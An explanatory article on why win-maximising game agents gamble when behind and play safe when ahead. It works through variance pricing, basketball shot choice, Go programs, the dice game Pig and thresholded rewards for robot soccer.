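# Why game-playing agents take more risk when losing and less when winning

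## What is the difference between playing to win and playing for points?

In basketball, Go and many card games, whoever has more points at the end wins. The margin usually doesn't matter. A team that wins a final by one point gets the same trophy as a team that wins by thirty. So trying to win as often as possible is a different aim from trying to finish as far ahead as possible on average.

Playing to win and playing for points usually lead to the same move, since players win by scoring points. They can lead to different moves when only a few moves remain to decide the result. A player who wants to win should often take a gamble when behind, even if it loses points on average, and give up points to avoid a gamble when ahead. This pattern appears in sports, in card and dice games, and in computer programs that learned to play Go. Anyone who trains a program with rewards therefore has to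 decide whether to reward winning or scoring points.

### Rewards, margins and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses the term *agent* for whatever chooses the actions and *policy* for the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The agent collects numerical rewards as it acts, and the best policy is the one with the largest expected total reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The *reward signal* is the number that training pushes the agent to maximize.

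Murphy notes that this is a case of a more general principle, maximising expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how good a result is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's slogan as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. The theory doesn't specify what the utilities are, and for a game, that is the point in dispute.

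Two quantities compete for the job. The *score margin* is the agent's score minus its opponent's, at the end of the game or at some moment during it. The *win probability* is the chance of finishing with a positive margin, given how both sides will play from here. (With ten seconds left in an American football playoff in January 2018, a statistical model put the Minnesota Vikings' win probability at 25.3%, according to Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen (2023), in *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation*. They scored on the last play, and it went to 1.)

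An agent can be rewarded for points or for winning. Suppose it gets +1 for every point it scores and −1 for every point it concedes. These rewards add up to the final margin, and the policy that maximises their expected total is *score-optimal*. Now suppose the agent is rewarded only at the end of the game, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If there are no draws and its win probability is p, its expected reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so maximising the reward means maximising p. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), a study of which of these rewards a learning program should get, calls the policy that does this *outcome-optimal*. Any other two numbers would produce the same policy, as long as a win gets the larger one.

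The *variance* of a random result is its average squared distance from its mean, so it measures how widely the result spreads. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) equates the risk a team takes with the variance of its final score, and "risk in points" has that meaning here.

### One last move

Suppose a game has one move left and the agent has two options. The safe move gains 1 point for certain. The risky move gains 4 points with probability 0.3 and loses 4 with probability 0.7, so on average it changes the margin by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.6 points. Its variance is 13.44, compared with zero for the safe move.

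A score-optimal agent always plays the safe move, because that move is better by 2.6 points on average, whatever the score.

Suppose the agent is 2 points behind. The safe move leaves it 1 point behind, and it loses. The risky move leaves it 2 points ahead with probability 0.3 and 6 points behind otherwise. Over a hundred such games, the score-optimal agent makes the safe move and loses every game by one point. The outcome-optimal agent takes the risk and wins about thirty games, even though it loses the other seventy or so by 6 points and its average margin is −3.6 instead of −1. Skinner similarly concludes that the weaker team's best plan in a sports match may be one that makes it lose by more on average.

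With a 2-point lead, the safe move always wins and the risky move loses 70% of the time, so here the outcome-optimal agent plays safe, just as the score-optimal agent does.

| Margin before the last move | Safe move | Risky move | Outcome-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 5 or more | certain win | certain win | either |
| Ahead by 4 | certain win | 30% win, 70% draw | safe |
| Level, or ahead by 1 to 3 | certain win | 30% win, 70% loss | safe |
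| Behind by 1 | certain draw | 30% win, 70% loss | depends on the value of a draw |
| Behind by 2 or 3 | certain loss | 30% win, 70% loss | risky |
| Behind by 4 | certain loss | 30% draw, 70% loss | risky, if a draw is worth anything |
| Behind by 5 or more | certain loss | certain loss | either |

An agent playing only to win does not always gamble when it is behind. At 1 point down, if a draw counts as half a win, the safe move is worth 0.5 and the risky one 0.3, so the agent should take the draw. If only a win counts, it should gamble. At both ends of the table, the choice of move doesn't affect the result, so the agent has no reason to prefer the move that gains a point to the one that loses 1.6 points on average.

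Real games produce the same conflict. Baumer and colleagues give a case from baseball. The score is level in the home team's half of the ninth and last inning, so a single run wins the game on the spot. The home team has nobody out and runners on first and third base. The fielding side can let the batter walk to first base on purpose, which fills the bases and makes it easier to put out the runner heading for home. In records from 1959 and 1960, teams in the original position went on to score 1.94 runs on average, and scored at least one run 87% of the time. With the bases full they averaged 2.22 runs, but scored at least one only 82% of the time. A fielding side that counted runs would never allow the walk. One that wants to stay in the game should, since it loses just as surely to one run as to four. (The figures themselves are shaky. They rest on 119 and 92 recorded cases, few enough for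 chance to produce a gap of five percentage points. The reasoning would survive a correction to the numbers, though the advice might not.)

The bidding program in *Bidding in Spades* (2019) does this deliberately. In Spades, a card game, partners bid for the number of tricks they expect to take out of the 13 in each round. In most rounds the program maximises expected points, because this is a good approximation to maximising the chance of winning the game. When the opponents are about to win, it may instead bid enough to bring the total of all bids to 14. There are only 13 tricks, so the two sides can't both succeed, and the program is betting that the opponents will fall short. This bid can raise the chance of winning even if its expected score is negative.

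In all these cases, taking or refusing the gamble lowers the player's expected score. A game in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust removes that effect, so the player's choices change only the risk. The game lasts ten turns. On each turn the player flips up to ten fair coins, gaining a point for each head and losing one for each tail. The opponent gets half a point per turn and so finishes on 5. The player's expected score is 0 under every policy, so a player who wanted only to maximise it would have no reason to prefer one policy to another, even though flipping no coins loses every game. Flipping all hundred coins wins 31% of games. The best policy, which flips many coins while behind and stops for good on reaching 6 points, wins 51%. Its average score is still 5 points below the opponent's, because its wins are narrow and many of its losses are large.

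### Risk in points and risk in win probability

The outcome-optimal agent neither enjoys risk when it is behind nor dislikes it when it is ahead, though its moves alone might suggest that it does. Comparing how the two kinds of agent add up the same possibilities shows why. Let x be the number of points the agent gains from here on, P(x) the probability of gaining x points under some policy, and W(x) the probability of winning given that gain.

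expected points = Σ P(x) · x

win probability = Σ P(x) · W(x)

Baumer and colleagues give the second sum as a standard definition of win probability in sports. Both sums use the same probabilities but weight the results differently. Every extra point has the same weight in expected points, but in win probability a point has weight only if it changes who wins.

On the last move, W(x) is either 0 or 1, ignoring draws. For the agent that trails by 2, gaining 1 point has weight 0, gaining 4 has weight 1, and losing 4 has weight 0. Gaining 4 points instead of 1 therefore turns a loss into a win, while losing 4 makes no difference because the agent would lose with 1 point anyway. For the agent that leads by 2, the weights are 1, 1 and 0, so gaining 4 points instead of 1 makes no difference, while losing 4 turns a win into a loss. The agent is trying to win in both cases, but the number of points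 it needs from the last move is different.

The outcome-optimal agent is what economists call risk-neutral about win probability, meaning it considers only its average chance of winning and ignores the spread around that average. If it can choose between a position it wins half the time and a coin toss that leads to a 90% position or a 10% position, it is indifferent, because the toss also wins half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). If the better position were 80% instead of 90%, the toss would win only 45% of the time, and the agent would turn it down however far behind it was. The agent has no taste for risk itself, and it seeks or avoids risk in points because of the rule that turns points into wins.

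How much risk a player should take depends on whether the margin of victory counts. *Optimal minimax strategy in a dice game* (2009) solves two versions of a race to a target score in which a player decides after each roll whether to roll again or stop. In the first version, only winning counts. In the second, the winner also collects the number of points by which the loser fell short of the target. The main difference in the best play is that, in the second version, a player who is close to winning should risk another roll whatever the opponent's score.

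People also gamble when they are behind, but often for a different reason. In prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose, each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before, so a person facing a sure loss will often prefer a gamble whose average result is the same or worse. People do this even when every dollar lost counts in full, and then it can be a mistake. The outcome-optimal agent, by contrast, gambles because losing by more points is no worse for it than losing by fewer.

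### Go, and the programs that learned it

Much of the evidence on the choice of reward comes from Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and score by surrounding territory and capturing stones. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points called *komi*. Komi usually includes a half point, which rules out draws. Go players call the win probability the "winrate". Go has no dice or hidden cards, so the role of variance is not obvious at first.

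Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the three techniques that matter here.

*Self-play* is training in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts, then improved by playing against its own earlier versions. Its reward was zero on every move until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

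A *value network* is a neural network that estimates how good a position is as a single number. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's value network to predict the winner, using 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. Designers can just as well train a value network to predict the final score.

The program looks ahead using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores many continuations of the game. Each time, it follows the moves that have done best so far, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried, until it reaches a position it has not examined. It evaluates that position and adds the result to the running average of every move that led there. AlphaGo's evaluation combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. When time ran out, the program played the move it had visited most.

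DeepMind's later programs kept the same kind of reward. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, maximised the probability of winning. AlphaZero also played chess and shogi (Japanese chess), which can end in draws, so it maximised the expected result, with a loss scored as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The margin of victory doesn't affect these scores. A simulated game that Black wins by half a point adds as much to the average as one that Black wins by forty, which is why AlphaGo could give away territory while it was ahead without lowering its reward.

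## Why does extra variance help the side that is behind?

With one move left, a player can list every possible result and count the wins. Earlier in a game there are too many continuations to list, but the final margin is the sum of many separate gains and losses, and such sums tend to follow the *normal distribution*, the bell-shaped curve. (The central limit theorem proves this for a large number of independent gains and losses, as long as no single one dominates the total.) The mean and the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, completely determine a normal distribution, so we can use a little algebra to find how a wider spread of results changes the chance of winning.

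### From expected margin to win probability

Let m be the expected final margin and s its standard deviation. The agent wins if the margin finishes above zero. Under the normal distribution, the probability of this is

win probability = Φ(m/s)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is less than z. It rises from 0 to 1 as z rises, and Φ(0) is 0.5. According to *The Implied Volatility of a Sports Game* (Polson and Stern, 2015), a team wins 69% of the time when its expected margin is half a standard deviation, 84% when it is one, and 97.7% when it is two. The curve is symmetrical, so a team that expects to lose by one standard deviation still wins 16% of the time.

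The standard deviation can be inferred from betting odds. Before the Super Bowl of February 2013, bettors expected the Baltimore Ravens to lose by 4 points, and the odds gave them a 35.3% chance of winning. Under the normal model those two figures fit together only if the standard deviation is about 10.6 points. (The Ravens won by 3.)

Win probability depends only on the ratio m/s. Raising s moves that ratio towards zero from either side, and so moves the win probability towards 50%. That is good for an agent that expects to lose and bad for one that expects to win. The derivative gives the same result:

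d(win probability)/ds = −(m/s²) · φ(m/s)

The factor φ(m/s), the height of the bell curve at m/s, is always positive, so the derivative has the opposite sign to m. The derivative is positive when the agent is behind, negative when it is ahead, and zero when m is zero.

| Situation | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, ordinary plan | −6 | 10 | 27.4% |
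| Behind, riskier at no cost | −6 | 12 | 30.9% |
| Behind, riskier but half a point worse | −6.5 | 12 | 29.4% |
| Behind, riskier but 1.5 points worse | −7.5 | 12 | 26.6% |
| Ahead, ordinary plan | +6 | 10 | 72.6% |
| Ahead, riskier at no cost | +6 | 12 | 69.1% |
| Ahead, safer but half a point worse | +5.5 | 8 | 75.4% |

An agent 6 points behind should accept the third plan in the table and refuse the fourth, while an agent 6 points ahead should give up half a point to play more safely.

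Extra variance that doesn't lower the expected score helps some trailing agents more than others. Raising s from 10 to 11 adds about 2.3 percentage points to the win probability of an agent that expects to lose by 10, roughly the deficit at which the effect is largest. It adds only about 0.18 points for an agent that expects to lose by 30. Raising s alone can't make the weaker side the favourite, because its win probability approaches 50% but never reaches it. Changing plans during the match can make it the favourite. *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (Anselmi and Gaujal, 2026) describes a chess player who is more likely to lose than win any single game, but who wins more two-game matches than she loses by attacking in the first game and defending in the second if she is ahead.

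### The break-even price of variance

Riskier plans usually cost something, so the agent needs to know how much to pay. Write V for the variance, s². The win probability stays the same as long as the ratio m/√V does. If the mean changes by a small amount dm and the variance by dV, the ratio changes by

dm/√V − m · dV/(2V√V)

Setting this to zero gives dm/dV = m/(2V). When m is negative, the agent can therefore let its expected margin fall by up to

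|m|/(2s²)

for each extra unit of variance. This is the break-even price of variance. An agent that is ahead has the same figure with the sign reversed. It should pay up to m/(2s²) points to remove a unit of variance, and should want at least that much in return for accepting one. At m = 0 the price is zero, so the agent should simply maximise its expected margin.

The agent at −6 with a standard deviation of 10 can give up about 6/200, or 0.03, points per unit of added variance without lowering its chance of winning. Raising the standard deviation from 10 to 12 adds 44 units of variance (144 − 100), so at that rate the agent could give up 1.32 points. The exact figure is 1.2, because −7.2/12 equals −6/10. The estimate is too high because the formula holds for small changes, and the rate falls as variance accumulates.

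Some ways of adding variance sacrifice too many expected points. A basketball player who makes 60% of his two-point shots could raise the variance of his score by missing more of them on purpose. Dropping to 50% would raise the variance per shot from 0.96 to 1, but he would lose an average of 0.2 points per shot, or 5 points per unit of added variance. Skinner notes that, when plays are independent, a team never improves its chance of winning by deliberately scoring less often.

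### Two-pointers and three-pointers

Basketball offers a much cheaper source of variance. A shot from close range is worth two points and a shot from behind a marked arc is worth three. Skinner and Goldman (2015), in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball*, imagine a player who makes 60% of his two-point shots and 40% of his three-point shots. Both are worth 1.2 points on average, but their variances differ:

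two-pointer: 0.6 × (2 − 1.2)² + 0.4 × (0 − 1.2)² = 0.96

three-pointer: 0.4 × (3 − 1.2)² + 0.6 × (0 − 1.2)² = 2.16

Over ten independent shots the variances add up, so the player scores 12 points give or take 3.1 with twos, and 12 give or take 4.65 with threes. Skinner and Goldman advise shooting threes against a friend who will score 15, and twos against a friend who will score 8.

Threes also do better under the normal model, which gives the player a 26% chance against 15 points, compared with 17% for twos. In the exact count, however, the player beats 15 outright about equally often, 16.7% of the time with twos and 16.6% with threes. The advantage of threes comes from draws, since five threes make exactly 15 and no number of twos does. If a draw counts as half a win, threes are worth 26.7%. With only ten shots, the set of possible scores can matter as much as the spread, which is one reason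 to calculate exactly when few plays remain.

*Decisions in the Basketball Endgame* (2025) found, using records from the National Basketball Association (NBA), that two-point and three-point shots have had statistically indistinguishable expected points in regular play since the 2019–20 season. A trailing team can therefore increase its variance by shooting more threes and lose almost no expected points, at least for the first few extra attempts.

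### The price rises as time runs out

Suppose two evenly matched sides have τ steps left, each step adds variance σ² to the margin, and the agent currently leads by d points (negative if it trails). Its expected final margin is d and the remaining variance is σ²τ, so its win probability is Φ(d/(σ√τ)) and the break-even price of variance becomes

|d|/(2σ²τ)

For a given deficit, halving the time left doubles the expected score an agent should be willing to give up for the same small increase in variance. The agent should therefore be nearly indifferent to risk early in a game and willing to give up a lot of expected score for it near the end.

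If one side is stronger, a team's expected final margin is its current lead plus the margin it expects over the remaining time. A team that expects to lose by 4 over a whole match expects to lose the second half by 2, so if it leads by 1 at half-time, its expected final margin is 1 − 2 = −1. It should lean slightly towards risk even though it is ahead.

Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015), in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, provide the numbers for real games. They treated the lead as a random walk, a quantity that moves up and down in independent random steps, and compared the model with about 40,000 games in four sports. Their estimate for NBA basketball implies that the margin gains about 0.078 units of variance per second. (Scores aren't quite independent, because a team that scores hands the ball to its opponent. The estimate allows for this, and would be almost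 twice as large otherwise.)

The table applies that figure to a 6-point gap between equal teams. The last two columns show how often a three-pointer must go in to be as good as a two-pointer that goes in 60% of the time. When the score is level, the three-pointer must go in 40% of the time.

| Time left | Win probability, 6 behind | Break-even price of variance | Three-point success needed, 6 behind | Three-point success needed, 6 ahead |
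|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 28.6% | 0.027 | 39.0% | 41.1% |
| 12 minutes | 21.2% | 0.053 | 37.9% | 42.2% |
| 4 minutes | 8.3% | 0.16 | 34.3% | 46.8% |

At half-time the two teams should choose almost the same shots. With four minutes left, the trailing team should take many three-pointers that the leading team should turn down.

The random walk model fits basketball well. Clauset and colleagues call a lead "safe" if the other team never draws level again. Under the model, a 10-point lead with 7.87 minutes left has a 90% chance of being safe. The leading team's chance of winning is higher, about 95%, because an equally strong opponent that draws level still loses half the time. Across leads of all sizes, the model overstated the safety of NBA leads by at most 6.2%. The model fits American football less well. Small football leads are much safer than it predicts, perhaps because many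 of the teams are badly mismatched.

Variance hurts a team that is ahead and helps one that is behind, and both effects grow as the clock runs down, so no single penalty for variance can be right throughout a game. *Efficient Frontier Optimization of NBA Shot Selection Using Markov Reward Processes* (Duma and Benaharon, 2026) scores each mix of shots by its expected points minus a fixed penalty for variance, among other terms, and concludes that NBA teams take slightly too many threes. The fixed penalty may be reasonable for a team that usually leads, but a team that is behind should add a bonus for variance instead.

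### The curve behind the price

The same result follows from the shape of W(d), the probability of winning with a lead of d. When time remains, W(d) is an S-shaped curve. It is nearly flat when the agent is far behind, because an extra point hardly helps. It gets steeper as the deficit shrinks, is steepest when the score is level, and flattens as the lead grows. So the curve is *convex* (bending upwards) when the agent is behind and *concave* (bending downwards) when it is ahead.

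Suppose two sides are equally strong, and the change in the score margin over the rest of the game has a standard deviation of 10 points. An agent that trails by 6 wins 27.4% of the time. Gaining 5 points would raise this by 18.6 percentage points to 46.0%, while losing 5 would lower it by 13.9 to 13.6%. An even-odds bet of 5 points therefore raises the agent's chance of winning the game. The agent should take the bet even if its chance of winning the bet is only 43%. An agent that leads by 6 should take the same bet only if that chance is at least 57%.

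For small gambles, the curve gives the price directly. A gamble that costs c points on average and adds variance v changes the win probability by approximately

−c · W′(d) + ½ · v · W″(d)

where W′ is the slope of the curve and W″ measures how it bends. Setting this to zero gives c/v = W″/(2W′), and for the normal curve this is −d/(2σ²τ), the price found above. Economists measure a person's dislike of risk by the same ratio with the sign changed and without the 2.

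Biologists have applied the idea to animals looking for food. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts an early experiment in which Caraco and colleagues let small birds called yellow-eyed juncos choose between two feeders. One gave a constant amount of seed, and the other gave a variable amount with the same average. Birds short of energy preferred the variable feeder, while well-fed birds preferred the constant one. The pattern may not be general, as *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes the support from later experiments as "only weak".

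### Skinner's advice for underdogs

Skinner turned the normal model into a method for choosing plays. A play worth v points with success rate p adds vp to the team's expected score and v²p(1 − p) to its variance. The team adds these up over the plays in each plan, does the same for its opponent, and picks the plan with the largest m/s, the expected margin divided by its standard deviation.

Skinner's main example is a team that makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, against a better team that makes 55% of its twos. Switching from twos to threes lowers the weaker team's expected score by 10% and raises the variance of its score by 90%. Skinner finds that the switch improves the team's chance of winning when it trails by more than 0.39 points for each possession left, or about 8 points with 20 possessions left. At 12 points down with 20 possessions left, shooting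 threes raises that chance from 1.3% to 1.8%, but also raises the team's expected margin of defeat from 14 points to 16.

Suppose an American football team needs to gain a certain number of yards in a fixed number of plays and has three options. A run gains 3 yards with probability 0.9, a short pass gains 10 with probability 0.25, and a desperate long throw (a "Hail Mary") gains 50 with probability 0.02. These plays average 2.7, 2.5 and 1 yards. By Skinner's rule, the team should run if it needs less than 2.8 yards per play, pass if it needs between 2.8 and 4.9, and throw long if it needs more. The second threshold is less reliable because the long throw usually has to work only once, so the outcome depends on a single rare success rather than the sum of many small gains.

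In practice a team wouldn't switch entirely from one kind of shot to another, because defenders would adjust. Skinner models this with a team that always makes 50% of its twos but makes a smaller share of its threes as it takes more of them. This team maximises its expected points by taking threes on about 21% of its shots. Raising that to 25% adds 0.043 units of variance and lowers expected points by only 0.002 per shot. The team gives up about 0.05 points per unit of variance, slightly less than the team in the earlier table should give up when it is 6 points behind with 12 minutes left. Even a small deficit justifies a small shift towards threes, because expected points change very little near their maximum.

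A weaker team can also change the length of the game, and here the usual advice about variance can reverse. If the 50% team plays the 55% team using only twos, and every possession takes 16 seconds, each side has 90 possessions in a 48-minute game, and the weaker team wins about 25% of the time. If it uses 24 seconds per possession instead, each side has 72 and it wins about 27%. Stalling reduces the variance, which hurts the underdog. But it reduces the expected defeat by more, because the expected margin grows in proportion to the number of possessions and the standard deviation only with its square root. Skinner finds that stalling can help a team that is already behind, if the deficit is small and plenty of time remains. (He assumes the team shoots just as well when it plays slowly.)

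The stronger team can make the opposite trade, giving up expected points to reduce variance. In "Hack-a-Shaq", named after the poor free-throw shooter Shaquille O'Neal, a team fouls an opponent on purpose so that he takes two unguarded shots worth one point each. Two such shots have half the variance of one two-pointer with the same success rate. If the opponents make 50% of their twos and 55% of their free throws, fouling gives them an extra 0.1 points per possession on average, but it still improves the leading team's chance of winning when its lead is more than about 0.63 points per remaining possession.

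### Do real teams follow the rule?

Professional basketball teams adjust their risk correctly only when they are losing. Goldman and Rao tested this in *Live by the Three, Die by the Three?*, using four years of NBA records. They reasoned that a team that values risk more should accept worse three-pointers, so its success rate with threes should fall relative to its success rate with twos. They found this pattern in trailing teams. Leading teams should become less cautious as their lead shrinks, but they became more cautious. Skinner and Goldman add that players also take more risk when they have a large lead, when they should take less.

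A coach may avoid a risky plan for reasons other than winning. Skinner points out that such a plan makes a humiliating defeat more likely, which could get the coach fired.

*Allocation Before the Clock* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much the curve matters compared with everything else that changes when a team falls behind. It analysed 164 professional games from 2025 of League of Legends, a computer game in which teams of five fight over valuable targets that appear at known times. Trailing teams committed three or more players to a target less often than leading teams did, by 19 percentage points, although by the argument from convexity they should have been readier to fight.

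Gao and colleagues then modelled the choice, using win probabilities estimated from 2,678 other games. In the model, the curvature of win probability pushes trailing teams towards fighting by only 1.5 percentage points, and differences in how individual teams behave cancel that out. The model explains only about a quarter of the observed gap. Nearly all of that part comes from the trailing teams' circumstances, since they have weaker players at that point in the game and are often further from the target. Trailing teams should accept a fight at slightly worse odds than the leaders would, but the odds they face are often worse than that.

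## How does an agent work out how much risk to take?

The break-even price of variance is an approximation, but an agent that knows the probabilities in a game can find its best choices exactly with *dynamic programming*. This method starts from the end, where the result is known, and works backwards one decision at a time. *Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2017) illustrates it with a two-game chess match like Anselmi and Gaujal's, which is small enough to solve by hand.

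### A chess match solved backwards

Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player* gives a numerical example. Before each game, a player chooses either bold play, which wins 45% of the time and loses 55%, or timid play, which draws 90% of the time and loses 10%. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. If the match is tied after two games, the players continue until someone wins a game.

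The calculation starts with this tie-break. Timid play never wins a game, so the player has to play boldly, which wins 45% of the time. A tied match is therefore worth 0.45 to her.

Now consider the second game. If she won the first, a draw is enough to win the match, and a loss leads to the tie-break. Timid play then wins the match with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945. Bold play wins it with probability 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.6975. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

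| Score before the second game | Match wins if bold | Match wins if timid | Better style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 69.8% | 94.5% | timid |
| Level | 45.0% | 40.5% | bold |
| Behind | 20.3% | 0% | bold |

The table now gives the player's chance of winning the match after each possible result of the first game. Bold play wins that game 45% of the time and loses it 55% of the time, so it wins the match with probability 0.45 × 0.945 + 0.55 × 0.2025 = 0.537. Timid play in the first game wins only 42.5% of matches. The best policy is therefore to play boldly when level or behind and timidly when ahead. This policy wins 53.7% of matches, even though the player is the underdog in every game. Playing boldly in every game would win 42.5%.

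Bold and timid play both average 0.45 points per game (for timid play, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45), but the variance of the margin is eleven times larger under bold play. The choice of style therefore changes only the player's risk, as in Chalkdust's coin game, and she can switch styles once she knows the first result.

With the best policy, she is still behind by an average of 0.2 points after the first two games, because her wins are narrower than her losses, as in the coin game. She wins by one point 40.5% of the time, ties 29.25% of the time and loses by two points 30.25% of the time.

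If timid play still draws 90% of games, she has to win at least 42.2% of games with bold play to be the favourite in the match. The result also depends on an opponent who never adapts. In a comment that Cut the Knot reproduces, Jakub Šimek points out that the opponent's style makes the strategy possible. An opponent who could also play safely after winning the first game would take back some or all of the advantage.

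### Pig, a race with no clock

The dice game Pig has many more decisions. On each turn a player rolls a die as often as she likes and adds up the results. If she stops, or "holds", she banks the total. If she rolls a 1, she loses the points from that turn and the die passes to her opponent. The first player to bank 100 points wins.

It's easy to find the policy that scores the most points per turn. Suppose the player has t points at risk. A roll of 2 to 6 adds its own value, and a roll of 1 loses all t, so one more roll changes her total on average by

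(2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 − t/6 = (20 − t)/6

In the dice game Pig, the expected gain from rolling again is positive when a player's turn total is below 20 and negative when it is above 20. According to *A non-iterative algorithm for generalized Pig games* (Crocce and Mordecki, 2018), she should hold once she has 20 or more, which earns 8.14 points per turn on average.

But this rule ignores the opponent's score. *Playing Pig Optimally* (2020) gives an example in which the opponent has 99 points, and the player has 78 banked and 20 at risk. If she holds, she will have 98, and each player will need one successful roll to win. Let w be the chance of winning for whoever rolls next. That player wins at once with probability 5/6, and otherwise the opponent is in the same position, so

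w = 5/6 + (1/6)(1 − w)

which gives w = 6/7. Holding hands the die to the opponent and leaves the player with a 1/7 chance, about 14%. Rolling again wins at least 83% of the time. In expected points the two choices are exactly equal.

The full solution has the same form. Write win(i, j, k) for the chance of winning when the player to move has i points banked, the opponent has j, and k points are at risk. The player takes the larger of two numbers:

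hold: 1 − win(j, i + k, 0)

roll: (1/6)[1 − win(j, i, 0)] + (1/6)[win(i, j, k + 2) + … + win(i, j, k + 6)]

In both lines, "1 − win" appears where the opponent moves next. Any total that reaches 100 counts as a win.

Pig can't be solved just by working backwards, as the chess match can, because the game can return to the same position. If both players roll a 1, neither score changes. The value of a position therefore depends partly on itself, as w did above. Notes on the game from Gettysburg College mention a variant in which a 1 scores a point. In that variant positions never recur, so one pass backwards from the end is enough.

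The computer scientists Todd Neller and Clifton Presser published the first optimal policy for ordinary Pig in *Optimal Play of the Dice Game Pig* (2004). They used *value iteration*, which starts with a guess for every position, uses the equations to update all the guesses, and repeats until they stop changing. Crocce and Mordecki later avoided this repetition. For each pair of scores, they reduce the circular part to two equations with two unknowns, solve those, then move to the next pair. If both players play optimally, the player who starts wins 53.06% of games.

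The optimal policy is too complicated to memorise. Neller and Presser (2010), in *Practical Play of the Dice Game Pig*, looked for a simple rule that comes close to it, and found one that needs only three numbers. Rosetta Code's *Pig the dice game/Player*, a collection of sample programs, quotes it:

- If either player has 71 points or more, keep rolling until you win or roll a 1.
- Otherwise, hold at 21 plus one eighth of the amount by which you trail.

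If you are ahead, the second part lowers the number. When the score is 30 to 62, the trailing player should hold at 25 and the leader at 17. The trailing player therefore rolls again with 24 at risk. This loses her 0.67 points on average and adds about 111 units of variance, so she gives up only 0.006 points per unit. The leader holds with 17 at risk, even though another roll would gain her half a point on average.

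The first part of the rule makes a player take risks even when she is ahead. When one good turn could win the game, trying to finish may be safer than handing over the die. Pig has no clock for the leader to run out, so her opponent keeps getting turns until somebody reaches 100.

An agent wins somewhat more often if it takes account of the opponent's score. *Playing Pig Optimally* reports that an optimal player beats one who always holds at 20 in 58.7% of games when the optimal player starts, and in 52.2% when she goes second. A player can get some of that advantage without considering the opponent's score. In *Optimal minimax strategy in a dice game*, which studies a race to 200, the optimal policy won 52% of ten million simulated games against a policy designed to reach the target in as few turns as possible. *Deriving the Optimal Strategy for the Two Dice Pig Game* (2022) solves a version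 with two dice, in which a double 1 also wipes out the player's banked score. In that version, the best fixed rule, holding at 23, wins 47.5% of games against optimal play.

These gains are small because the correct adjustment is small for much of the game. In the race to 200, the optimal policy is to hold at 20 while both scores are low. The policy becomes riskier as the opponent's score rises, and once the opponent has 187 or more, the player should never hold.

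### The general method

Colin McMillen and Manuela Veloso worked on teams of soccer-playing robots that changed tactics according to hand-written rules, such as playing aggressively when losing with less than a minute left. In *Thresholded Rewards* (2007), they replaced such rules with a calculation that works for any game with a score and a fixed length, as long as the probabilities are known.

The starting point is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of decisions under uncertainty. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a reward for each situation, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. These probabilities depend only on the current situation and action. If the reward at each step is the change in the score margin, the ordinary solution is the score-optimal policy.

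McMillen and Veloso add the time left and the current margin to the description of the situation, so "We have the ball in midfield" becomes "we have the ball in midfield, one goal down, with 30 steps left". They also replace all the rewards along the way with a single reward at the end of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. They call this a thresholded-rewards problem.

The expanded problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so ordinary methods can solve it. It is also easier to solve than Pig, because the time left falls by one at every step and no situation can recur. Let V(s, t, d) be the expected final reward in situation s with t steps left and a margin of d. With no time left, V is simply +1, 0 or −1. For every earlier step,

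V(s, t, d) = the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′, t − 1, d + R(s′))

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R(s′) is the change in the margin when the agent reaches s′. The agent calculates V for one step left, then for two, and so on up to the full length of the game, recording the best action each time. The resulting policy depends on the time left and the score as well as the situation.

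The work grows in proportion to

A × S² × h² × m

where A is the number of actions, S the number of situations in the original problem, h the number of steps and m the largest possible change in the margin in one step. Time enters squared because a longer game has more steps and also more possible margins at each step. A game twice as long takes about four times the work, and so does a game with twice as many situations.

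### Three ways to play robot soccer

McMillen and Veloso demonstrate the method on a much simplified game of soccer. At each step the team chooses one of three plays, each with a fixed probability of producing a goal for each side. The last two columns follow from these probabilities.

| Play | Team scores | Opponent scores | No goal | Average change in margin | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
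| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0 | 0.100 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | 25% | −0.25 | 0.688 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | 97% | −0.01 | 0.030 |

A score-optimal team always chooses the balanced play, since the other two lose goals on average. In a 120-step game, it wins 44.2% of the time, loses 44.2% and draws 11.6%.

The last two steps are enough to show why an outcome-optimal team does better. When the team is a goal behind with one step left, the offensive play equalises 25% of the time, so the position is worth −0.75, compared with −0.95 under the balanced play. When the team is a goal ahead, the defensive play makes the position worth +0.98. When the score is level, the balanced play is best and the position is worth 0.

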